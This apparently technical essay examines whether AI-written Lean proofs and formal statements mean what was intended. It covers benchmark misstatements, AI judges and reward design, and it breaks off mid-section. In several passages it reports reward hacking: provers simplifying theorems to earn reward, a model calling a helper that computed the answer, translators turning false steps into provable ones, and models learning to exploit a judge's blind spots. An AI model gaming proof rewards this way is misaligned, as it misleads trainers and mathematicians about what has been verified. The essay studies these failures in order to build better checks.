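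Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw could be a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement. The specialist betting against this expects more kernel bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but points out that Lean gives experts many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code. People would therefore probably catch a false proof of a famous conjecture. These inspections offer less protection in training, where nobody reads most of the lemmas that earn reward, unless the trainer automates them.

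## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

Even a flawless kernel can certify the wrong theorem, because it establishes only that a formal statement has a proof. A person or an AI model wrote that statement, usually by translating it from ordinary language, and the translation may mean something different. The fourth premise of the argument for lemma credit is statement fidelity, which means that each formal statement has the same meaning as the informal one.

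### Fidelity, truth and proof

A faithful translation of a false claim, such as "a > b and b > c together imply c > a", is also false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent correction" for turning a false claim into a true formal statement, and "error induction" for turning a true claim into a false one. A translation can also keep a claim's truth value but lose the rest of its meaning. The paper's example is an imaginary translator that turns every true claim into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1.

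This makes fidelity hard to define. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) calls a formal statement faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. The definition sensibly allows for differences in wording, but it is too permissive for theorems. Any two proved statements imply each other, so 0 = 0 is provably equivalent to Fermat's last theorem. A better definition would require a proof of equivalence that doesn't prove either statement along the way.

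A formal statement can also match the original theorem while its proof differs from the original proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to translate this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The Lean theorem was right, but its proof was no evidence that the original argument worked.

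Even a formal statement that matches the text exactly may not be what people wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The proof uses a carefully designed external force. The official problem allows such a force, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, but most experts had been thinking about fluids without one. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. A Lean version of the official problem would therefore match its wording but not the question most experts cared about.

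### Small mistakes that change a theorem

The Xena post has a short example of a misstatement, a version of Fermat's last theorem that amounts to this:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement because it is well-formed, but it is missing the hypotheses that a and b are positive.

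Forgetting about 0 can also make a theorem too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem of this kind in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean problems. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to show that n divides aₙ. The formal version leaves out the word "positive". Lean's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the hypothesis says that an empty sum, which is 0, equals 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the statement is vacuous, and a proof needs only two lines:

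```lean
theorem n_divides (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ k : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ k.divisors, a d = 2 ^ k) (n : ℕ) : n ∣ a n := by
  have h0 := h 0
  simp at h0
```

Contradictory hypotheses can be subtle. An earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had a theorem about an infinite repeating word with minimal period N. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period, and no word meets the requirement.

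Mohammad and Sheikh use the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, compact means closed and bounded.) The faithful version says that if K is nonempty, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Without "nonempty", the theorem is false, since the empty set is compact and contains no x. If the quantifiers are in the wrong order, the statement says that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because one can take x = y. A prover could prove both the faithful version and the trivial one, so its success would not show which one it had been given.

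A different sort of mistake comes from Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. One FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, ...} and M is {2, 5, 10, ...}, so the original claim that M is a proper subset of N is true. With Lean's subtraction, b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, so N no longer contains 1 or 2. This makes N a proper subset of M, so the formal statement is false.

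Lean also defines any number divided by zero to be 0. The claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is therefore true in Lean, with x = 0, although it is false in ordinary mathematics. These conventions are deliberate. In a 2023 discussion among Lean users, Johan Commelin said that well-chosen default values greatly reduce the need to check side conditions, though they can occasionally be a "footgun". A translator who overlooks them can change a theorem without noticing.

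Finally, a definition may not mean what its name suggests. A competition problem in CombiBench starts with 997 points in the plane and colours the midpoint of every two of them red. The task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version defined `red_points` using all pairs of points, including each point paired with itself, so it coloured the original points red as well. The statement also did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the theorem was false.

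A reader can check that definition in a minute, but statements in research mathematics often depend on far more code. According to the Xena post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines define the terms in the statement. The post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups (the exceptional cases in the classification), and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved.

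That is real evidence, but only against definitions that are too narrow. If a definition wrongly excluded a group, the classification would probably be false and so have no valid proof. But a definition that let in too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove, and nothing in the proof would reveal the error.

It therefore matters whether an error makes a statement weaker or stronger. A theorem that is missing a hypothesis covers more cases, so it is stronger, and it may be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless group missing hypotheses with errors that make a statement weaker and so easier to prove.

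| Error | Usual effect on the theorem |
|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis, such as "K is nonempty" | Stronger, and often false |
| Missing condition inside a hypothesis, such as "for every positive n" | Weaker, and sometimes vacuous |
| Missing part of the conclusion | Weaker |
| "For every y there is an x" in place of "there is an x for every y" | Weaker, and often trivial |
| Subtraction, division or a definition with an unintended meaning | Either |

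A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. One of the audit's examples omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which the audit calls essential. The result is that every linear map has the same range on some subspace that meets its kernel only in 0. This also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace has a complement, so the formal statement is true even though it differs from the textbook's.

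### How common misstatements are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Counting copies and corrected editions separately, they checked 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate of an error, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

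Neither number is an error rate. Most findings are warnings, for instance that a formula divides by something the program could not show to be nonzero. When a language model reviewed the warnings about ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them. A faulty problem can also be counted more than once if it appears in several versions of a set. And 199 findings, all in ProverBench, are about files that declare axioms, which is a different fault from a mistranslation.

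The full FormalMath set has 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. The true rate is probably much higher, because the checks test for mechanical faults and would miss most statements that are true but differ from what was meant.

These defects can raise or lower provers' scores. The researchers took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as stated, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively, so their scores on the faulty versions understated their ability. In ProofNet, by contrast, repairing statements that were weaker than the textbook exercises lowered the pass rates of the provers tested, though the paper gives no figures for the drop. The two effects can cancel, so a plausible overall score does not show that the problems are sound.

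Fresh machine translations seem to be worse than published problem sets. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh examined 400 randomly chosen translations of graduate-level analysis statements by one leading model and found that 19% had changed the original meaning. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 15% to 23%. The rate may not carry over to other fields or other models, and the paper doesn't name the one it tested. The paper is also careless in places, giving the size of its collection of test statements as 2,183 when its own table adds up to 2,132. The pilot is therefore only a rough indication that such errors are common.

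Another common fault is that the formal code states a different result from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. By the Xena post's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper concerns a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

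### The lemmas in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as an ordinary paper and as Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but object that some lemmas in the code differ from those in the paper, so the code does not confirm the paper's argument. They also proved a theorem about how hard faithful translation is in general, which the next section covers.

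One such lemma concerns an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions and has average 0. N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction:

N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂.

The lemma bounds the solution φ in terms of F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. Then the two versions are

- in the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
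- in Lean, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. The paper uses four extra derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the solution, while the Lean code uses five.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation can enlarge it by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by up to |k|ᵐ. The resulting terms have size at most about 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions their sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a more conservative estimate that requires terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

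The Lean lemma is weaker because, apart from constants, it bounds φ by a quantity at least as large as the one in the paper. For example, if F has only six continuous derivatives, the paper's estimate controls two derivatives of φ and the Lean estimate controls one. But in the Lean theorem F has derivatives of every order, so a later step can use an estimate that loses five derivatives instead of four, if it allows for the difference.

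In another example, the paper and the Lean version prove different bounds. Part of the paper shows that two solutions of the equations must be the same by bounding an integral that involves the difference between their pressures. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference in velocity. The Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The gradient appears because the Lean proof uses a more elementary estimate in place of a theorem that the paper cites.

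Bastounis and colleagues attribute such differences to the way AI systems produce Lean proofs. The system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, or another argument is easier to formalise, the system can change the lemmas. Lean has still checked the theorem, but it has checked the paper's lemma only in a version with five derivatives, so a reader who wants to cite the version with four cannot rely on the check.

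### When a misstated lemma matters

A misstated lemma cannot invalidate a finished proof, because Lean checks the derivation from the lemmas as written. Only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses have to express what was meant.

To trust a formal proof with 10,000 lemmas, a person can read one statement instead of 10,001.

Lemma credit loses this advantage, because a model can earn it for a misstated lemma that it never has to use in a further proof. If the model proves a vacuous version of a difficult lemma and the attempt ends there, the reward is a mistake that no later step corrects.

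A reconstruction check helps, because a lemma that is too weak for its role will make it fail. But a plan can still combine an easy lemma with an impossible one. For any theorem G, take the two lemmas "0 = 1" and "if 0 = 1, then G". Together they imply G, and the derivation needs both. The implication is vacuous, so the model can prove it at once and collect half the credit, although nobody can ever prove the other lemma. (In the earlier trick with an easy truth, all the difficulty was in the implication. Here it is all in the premise.)

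Realistic cases will be less obvious. A translator might give a variable the wrong type in one lemma, which makes its hypotheses contradictory. The check still passes and the vacuous lemma earns credit, but the plan cannot succeed because another lemma would have to prove those hypotheses. A trainer can reduce this risk by searching for counterexamples to the unproved lemmas, but such searches miss many false statements.

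We can test these distinctions on the derivative lemma by comparing the paper's version, the Lean version and a made-up third version in which the constant may depend on F. The third version swaps two quantifiers, so "one constant works for every F" becomes "every F has a constant that works". This is trivial once we know that a smooth solution exists. If F is not zero, the constant can be ‖φ‖ₘ divided by ‖F‖ₘ₊₄, and if F is zero, so is φ.

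| What the trainer rewards | Four extra derivatives | Five extra derivatives | Constant depends on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any provable translation of the lemma | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit |
| Only the paper's exact statement | Full credit | None | None |
| A lemma in a plan that passes the reconstruction check | Full credit | Full credit, if the plan allows for five | None, if the plan needs one constant for every F |

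If any provable translation is rewarded, the trivial version gets as much credit as the others. Requiring the paper's exact statement excludes the trivial version, but it also denies credit for the lemma with five derivatives, which was good enough for a complete proof of the theorem. The reconstruction check is the most useful because it tests whether a lemma is strong enough for its purpose, regardless of whether it matches the paper.

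A trainer should therefore not always want fidelity to an informal lemma. Fidelity matters most when no reconstruction check is possible, for example because the main theorem has no formal statement yet or the last step of the argument exists only in words. It also matters when people want to use the lemma elsewhere, since they will rely on what they think it means.

### Rewards for proofs favour easier statements

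A reward for proofs selects the misstatements that make a lemma easier, whereas random misstatements might do little damage, because most would make a lemma false and therefore unprovable. Suppose a translator misstates 19 of 100 hard lemmas, as in the pilot study. Suppose also that 10 of the misstated lemmas are false and nine are easy. If the prover proves 10% of the 81 faithful lemmas and 90% of the nine easy ones, it proves about eight of each. About half the rewarded lemmas are then misstated, although only 19% of all the lemmas were. This share grows as the faithful lemmas get harder.

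If the translator is fixed, mistranslated statements mostly waste the prover's practice. If the reward also trains the translator, it can learn to write more mistranslations that are easy to prove.

There is some evidence that models simplify theorems to make them easier to prove. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained Lean provers that could alter the theorem while writing its proof. A proof of an altered theorem earned half the usual reward, and the model that composed the problems also earned less when provers altered them. When the researchers removed both penalties, the prover increasingly simplified the theorems, and the share it altered in at least one of 16 proofs rose from 43% to 74% over four rounds of training. With the penalties, this share stayed below 40%. The share of individual proofs with an altered theorem may be much lower, since a theorem counts if even one of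 its 16 proofs altered it.

They kept the penalty mild because they feared a strict ban would also discourage the model from correcting its own mistakes. This seems a poor tradeoff when the trainer has set the theorem in advance, because tools such as Comparator can reject any change to it.

Tan saw similar behaviour in program verification. A model in training received full reward for programs that met their formal specifications without doing the intended task. In some cases, the prompt contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

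Translators can also favour provable statements when they aren't asked for a proof. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems, altered each one to make it false, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. A prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. The four models trained specially for translation often turned false steps into provable statements. One altered step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached a false conclusion. The translator made x a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible assumption.

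On the three harder sets of problems, the specialised model that was best at translating correct steps also made the most silent corrections. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often, although the specialised models are also far smaller, so their training may not be the only reason. Silent correction is worrying when lemmas earn credit, because a false lemma means that the plan has to change, and correcting it hides the error and gives a reward instead.

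Partial credit for fidelity can make the problem worse if the amounts are badly chosen. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into Lean and is trained with tiered rewards. During training, a program compares the system's theorem with a reference statement. The theorem counts as matched if each implies the other, and as half-matched if only one implies the other.

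| Theorem the system wrote | Unfinished proof | Complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Half-matched | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A complete proof of a half-matched theorem earns more than an unfinished proof of the right one. Suppose the system can always prove some weaker version but finishes the faithful version with probability p. Attempting the faithful version then earns 0.5 + 0.4p on average, which is less than the 0.6 for proving the weaker version whenever p is below 25%. The system therefore earns more on hard theorems by proving the weaker version. By the implication test alone, even 2 + 2 = 4 counts as at least half-matched, because it follows from any theorem.

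One easy change would be to give a complete proof of a half-matched theorem less than 0.50, so that an unfinished proof of the right theorem always earned more. *ReForm* (2025) separates translation from proving. Its translator earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the statement as grammatical and an AI judge finds it consistent with the original, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the statement can be proved, so the translator gains nothing by making it easier, though it can still gain by writing statements that fool the judge.

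## How the fidelity of a statement can be checked

Lean's kernel isn't given the original sentence, so a fidelity check needs something else, such as a second formal statement that somebody trusts, facts that the right statement should imply, or a reader who understands both Lean and the language of the original. Some of these checks can settle whether the formal statement of one famous theorem has the intended meaning, but they are far too slow for every lemma in a training run.

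### Comparing two formal statements

When a trusted person has already written the statement in Lean, a program such as Comparator can compare that version with the one being checked, symbol by symbol, along with the definitions each uses. This catches every difference, including harmless ones such as 3 ≥ r in place of r ≤ 3.

The harder part is finding someone to write the reference statement. In the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) wanted the Lean community to publish reference statements for many open problems. Timothy Chow replied that a famous conjecture is much easier to handle than a "random" lemma in a preprint, for which the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version has the same meaning. A lemma that a model has just invented is at least as hard to check.

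Experts also write wrong reference statements. One ProofNet exercise comes from a linear algebra textbook in which F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet's version covers only the complex numbers, and the experts who made a corrected edition of ProofNet later judged that version unfaithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how expert reviewers can miss a convention set on an earlier page.

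A prover can make the comparison less strict by trying to prove that the reference statement and the new statement imply each other, which allows for rewording. The prover may fail even when the two are equivalent. It may also succeed by proving each statement separately, which doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Limiting the prover to basic tactics reduces the second risk but makes it fail more often on equivalent statements.

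### Testing what a statement implies

Mohammad and Sheikh test a statement without a reference. Their system makes a damaged copy of the original sentence, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers. An AI model proposes probes, which are statements that should follow from the original but not from the damaged copy, or the reverse. The system translates the probes into Lean, and a prover has 30 seconds to decide whether each one follows from the formal statement. The score is the weighted share of probes that turn out as expected. The system accepts scores of at least 0.93, rejects those below 0.78 and sends the rest to a person.

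On the test set, this method caught 89.6% of misstated versions and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. An AI judge caught 63.3% of the misstated versions.

These figures need some caution because the test relies on a weak prover. If the original sentence is a theorem, its consequences are true, and a true probe follows from every statement, including 0 = 0. The test can distinguish a deep theorem from a trivial one only because a prover limited to 30 seconds and simple tactics usually can't prove the probe from scratch. A stronger prover would make this check worse. But the weak prover gave no answer on about 7% of the probes it should have been able to settle. The method also misses differences in convention that do not affect what is provable.

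Sanity lemmas are simpler. They are facts that should hold if a definition means what its name suggests. In the earlier problem about colouring midpoints red, points at 0, 2 and 4 on a line have midpoints at 1, 2 and 3, so there should be three red points. The early formal version also coloured the original points, so it gives five, and checking this one example would have exposed the mistake.

*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) provides machine-checked tests of this general kind for 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. An AI model proposes the tests, Lean checks them and experts review the results. This takes about 10 minutes per problem, and the model's first set of tests was complete for 85% of the problems. Ten minutes is little time to spend on a definition that thousands of lemmas will use, but a lot for a lemma that appears once.

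Two other mechanical tests can detect vacuous and false statements. To test for vacuity, a prover can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, or look for an example that satisfies them all. For the theorem that r ≤ 3, the values r = 1 and s = 0 satisfy both hypotheses, so the theorem is not vacuous. The counterexample search described earlier can show that a lemma is false. Neither test catches a lemma that is true and not vacuous but weaker than intended.

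A trainer also has to be careful about rejecting vacuous lemmas, because proofs by contradiction rely on them. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, one step shows that if √2 = p/q in lowest terms, then p is even. The hypothesis can never hold, so a strict vacuity filter would give no reward for valid steps like this one.

### Translating back into ordinary language

Another method is to give an AI model the Lean code without the original sentence and have it translate the code back into ordinary language. Someone then compares the translation with the original. This helps people who don't read Lean, and it can reveal a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion.

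However, translating the Lean statement back into English adds a second uncertain translation. Bastounis and colleagues point out that one must still show that this translation is faithful, which is the original problem in reverse. A model that recognises a well-known theorem may describe the usual version instead of the one in the code. The English can also obscure Lean's conventions. An accurate English version of the earlier theorem about sums over divisors would say "for every natural number k", and a reader could easily miss that this includes k = 0, which makes the theorem vacuous.

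### AI judges

An AI judge compares the sentence and the Lean code directly. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used judges to build a collection of 367,000 translated statements and train a translator. Each judge checks that the code includes every condition in the sentence and adds none, then answers "correct" or "incorrect". *MathForm* tested three judges on 200 translations labelled by human experts. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a fourth judge on 135 statements.

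| Judge | Use | Faithful statements accepted | Misstated ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | MathForm's final evaluation | 91.3% | 13.0% |
| QwQ-32B | MathForm's data filter | 88.7% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MathForm's training reward | 90.7% | 20.7% |
| FaithSieve's judge | Filter for Lean evidence | 91.3% | 65.0% |

(The last column for the MathForm judges follows from their published precision, recall and accuracy.)

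FaithSieve looks for the first error in a written proof, and it uses Lean to check individual steps. Its judge scores each translated step by

fidelity = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score.

All three scores run from 0 to 1. If the translation keeps one of two premises and the whole conclusion, and the overall score is 0.8, the fidelity is √(0.5 × 1) × 0.8 ≈ 0.57. A language model assigns all three scores, so the result may be less precise than the formula suggests.

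The judge accepted 13 of the 20 misstated steps in the sample. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%. The kinds of error it missed matter more than the rate. The 13 steps had added or strengthened assumptions, trivial or vacuous claims, or weakened conclusions. These errors all tend to make a statement easier to prove, so a reward for proofs favours them.

Even so, the judge was useful. With it, FaithSieve found the exact first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs. When the researchers disabled or loosened the judge, accuracy fell to 70.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% by reading the proofs without Lean, so Lean evidence about misstated steps was apparently slightly worse than no Lean evidence.

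Stronger judges give more accurate overall verdicts. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 460 statements, giving them the relevant context from the source and asking them to match each phrase with its formal counterpart. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, gave verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements). But it found every defect in only 34.3% of defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Repeated attempts helped little, since nearly two thirds of the defects went unnoticed in all three attempts.

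For a simple accept-or-reject reward, finding one defect is enough. Missed defects matter when a system revises a statement using the judge's comments, because it can repair one fault and leave another. Context matters for every use. When the researchers withheld it, some statements could be read as either faithful or unfaithful. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable, and usually supplied an assumption of its own instead. The same problem arises when a lemma is judged without the plan it came from.

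### Adding more checks

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) show in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* that adding a second judge can do harm as well as good when a system keeps revising a statement until every check passes. If the new judge rejects a faithful statement, the system revises it again and may introduce an error.

They prove a bound for a fixed sequence of candidates. Let w be the share of problems for which the system returns a misstated version that passes all checks, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. Suppose a new judge wrongly rejects a fraction f of those correct versions and wrongly accepts a fraction m of the misstated ones. The new share of misstated versions then lies between

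m × w and w + c × f.

With w = 10%, c = 70%, f = 9% and m = 21%, the new share lies between 2.1% and 16.3%. The upper figure is the worst case, in which every correct version that the judge rejects is replaced by a misstated one that passes.

The rule for deciding which revisions to keep also matters. In their experiments, a rule that prioritized progress with the proof assistant kept revisions that the judges had already flagged for changing the meaning. For lemma credit, this suggests finalizing the statement before the prover starts and rejecting an unfaithful one, however easy it is to prove.

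### A judge inside the reward

When a judge is part of a training reward, its mistakes affect which statements the model writes next, which doesn't happen when it filters a fixed collection. Each wrongly accepted statement makes similar statements more likely, so the model's errors shift towards those the judge misses. The judge's error rate measured before training then no longer applies, because it was measured on statements from a model that had not yet learned from the judge.

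MathForm's training method shows how this can happen. Its reward is 1 if the statement compiles in Lean and gpt-oss-20b judges it faithful, and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight translations of each sentence, and the trainer discards any group in which all eight get the same reward. Suppose a sentence is so hard that all eight translations are wrong, though they all compile. If the judge rejects them all, the trainer discards the group. If it accepts one, training reinforces a wrong translation. With a false acceptance rate of 20.7% and independent errors, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.793⁸, or 84%.

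The example makes the strong assumption that the judge's errors are independent, when a judge that wrongly accepts one translation will probably accept similar ones too. But the example still shows why judge errors matter most on hard statements, where correct translations are rare.

Text that has no mathematical effect may also influence a language model judge. A comment that paraphrases the original sentence, or a reassuring theorem name, could make a wrong statement look right. A trainer can strip comments and replace names before judging, but cannot list every feature that might influence the judge.

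Pu and colleagues did not test their judge against statements designed to fool it. They report that the pass rate on FATE-H, a set of hard algebra problems, rose from 0.30 to about 0.40 as the reward increased, and take this as a sign that the reward is reliable. This is weak evidence because the evaluation used another AI judge from the same family as the first, with the same prompt.

Their human evaluation is better evidence. Two experts examined one of the finished model's translations for each FATE-H problem and judged 42% both grammatical and faithful. This is close to the AI judge's figure, so that score was not wildly inflated after this fairly short training run on 3,000 examples. But the researchers did not report a human evaluation from before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the measured improvement was real.

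Other evidence is also mixed. *FormaRL* (2025) reports that removing either part of its reward, the grammar check or the AI judge, causes severe reward hacking. With both parts in place, a comparison of human and AI reviews found no evidence of it. In *ReForm*, human reviewers passed 86.1% of translations on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, while the AI judge passed 87.7% and 65.6%. The similar pass rates are reassuring, but they can hide errors that cancel out. The translators in these tests got no reward for proofs, so the results do not show what would happen when a model benefits from making its lemmas easier.

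A trainer can look for a judge's weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses the judge's false acceptances at that stage to predict which ones a model will learn to exploit.

### How many misstated lemmas earn a reward?

The number of rewards that go to misstated lemmas depends on the judge's error rate, how many lemmas are misstated, and which of those the prover can prove, so a trainer can't estimate it from the error rate alone.

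Take the earlier example of a translator that misstates 19% of hard lemmas, now with 1,000 lemmas instead of 100. The prover again proves 10% of the faithful lemmas and 90% of the easy misstated ones. MathForm's training judge then gives these results:

| | Faithful | Misstated and easy | Misstated and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas written | 810 | 90 | 100 |
| Accepted by the judge | 734 | 19 | 21 |
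| Proved and rewarded | 73 | 17 | 0 |

With the judge, 17 of the 90 rewarded lemmas are misstated, about 19%. Without it, 81 misstated lemmas would be rewarded, half of all those rewarded. The judge is clearly worth having, but it only brings the share of misstated lemmas back to where it was before the prover selected the easy ones.

The judge helps less on harder lemmas. If the prover proves only 1% of the faithful lemmas, about 7 of them earn a reward, and the same 17 misstated ones make up 70% of all rewarded lemmas. The result also depends on whether the judge misses easy misstatements more often than others. If it accepted 65% of the easy ones, as FaithSieve's judge did in its small sample, 53 would earn a reward in the first scenario, or 42% of all rewarded lemmas.

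### Expert reading, and three famous statements

A person who knows both Lean and the subject can read the statement and every definition beneath it. This check adapts to unfamiliar mathematics better than any other, but it is slow. Feng and colleagues needed about eight person-months to annotate their 460 statements, very roughly three hours each. That time included matching individual phrases, collecting context and a second review, so only judging whether a statement is faithful would take less. Even at five minutes per lemma, a training round with 8,192 attempts and four new lemmas per attempt would require more than 2,700 hours of reading.

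A failed project at Meta shows the risk of leaving most fidelity checks to AI models. In 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, AI systems did most of the fidelity checking. Lean users soon found serious errors. The project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader who looked through these formalisations could not find one without a fatal error.

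Careful reading is practical for an important theorem. On his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before trusting a theorem because of its Lean code. On November 20, 2026, eight days after his post, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the next day, explains how the proof met Buzzard's four criteria.

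| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A separate file contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools matched it to the theorem in Alpöge's code. |
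| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including two with formal proofs of their own soundness. |

Only the first question requires mathematical judgement about meaning. Here it was easy, because the statement is short. Mathlib's definition amounts to this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
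```

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a Lean function must have a value everywhere. The only term that is hard to check is `riemannZeta`. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the usual infinite series wherever the series converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these two sanity lemmas rule out a wrong definition.

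This statement was also written before its proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In the discussion that Rute opened in December 2025, Elliot Glazer already thought that people had thoroughly scrutinised it.

The formal classification of finite simple groups is much harder to vet. Its statement comes from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and imports more than 250,000 lines of it, including the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions mentioned earlier. Buzzard's main evidence for the statement is the proof itself.

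A proof generally cannot reveal definitions that let in too many groups, but it can sometimes rule out wrong definitions of the 26 sporadic groups. Suppose the code defines exactly 26 sporadic groups, each definition describes a single group, and the rest of the list is right. A proof of the theorem shows that every finite simple group is on the list, so the 26 definitions must cover all 26 real sporadic groups, and none of them can be wrong. This argument fails if one definition allows several groups. It also does not help with the infinite families on the list, where an extra group could go unnoticed.

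Buzzard's argument does not help with the Hodge conjecture, because no one has proved it. If a prover succeeded on the proposed Lean statement, the first thing to suspect would be an error in the more than 10,000 lines that add concepts missing from Mathlib.

A successful proof is even weaker evidence of fidelity when a model has just invented the lemma. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true and hard to prove, so a formal proof of a trivial version would have looked suspicious, whereas nobody has such expectations about a new lemma. A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but misstatements that make the lemma easier are more likely to get proved than faithful statements.

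### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop (the halting problem). Their theorem concerns expressions that may not refer to anything.

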